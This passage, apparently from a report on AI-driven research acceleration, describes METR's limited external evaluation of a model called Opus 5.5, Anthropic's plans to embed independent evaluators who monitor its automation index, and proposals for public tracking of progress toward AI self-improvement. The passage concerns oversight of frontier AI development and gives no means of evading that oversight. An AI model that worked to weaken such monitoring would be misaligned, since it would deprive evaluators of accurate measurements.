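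Anthropic says that external testing of Opus 5.5 was consistent with its conclusion. METR (2026) examined whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR was not paid and had ten working days of access to the model for capability tests, including a competition to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR states that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

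Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed independent evaluators, who will monitor measures such as its automation index and have access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would help most: how fast efficiency is improving inside each company, how research spending divides between people, data, experiments and running agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Anthropic's index partly covers the last of these. They found no public data on how much research spending goes to running agents, a share that bears directly on $r$.
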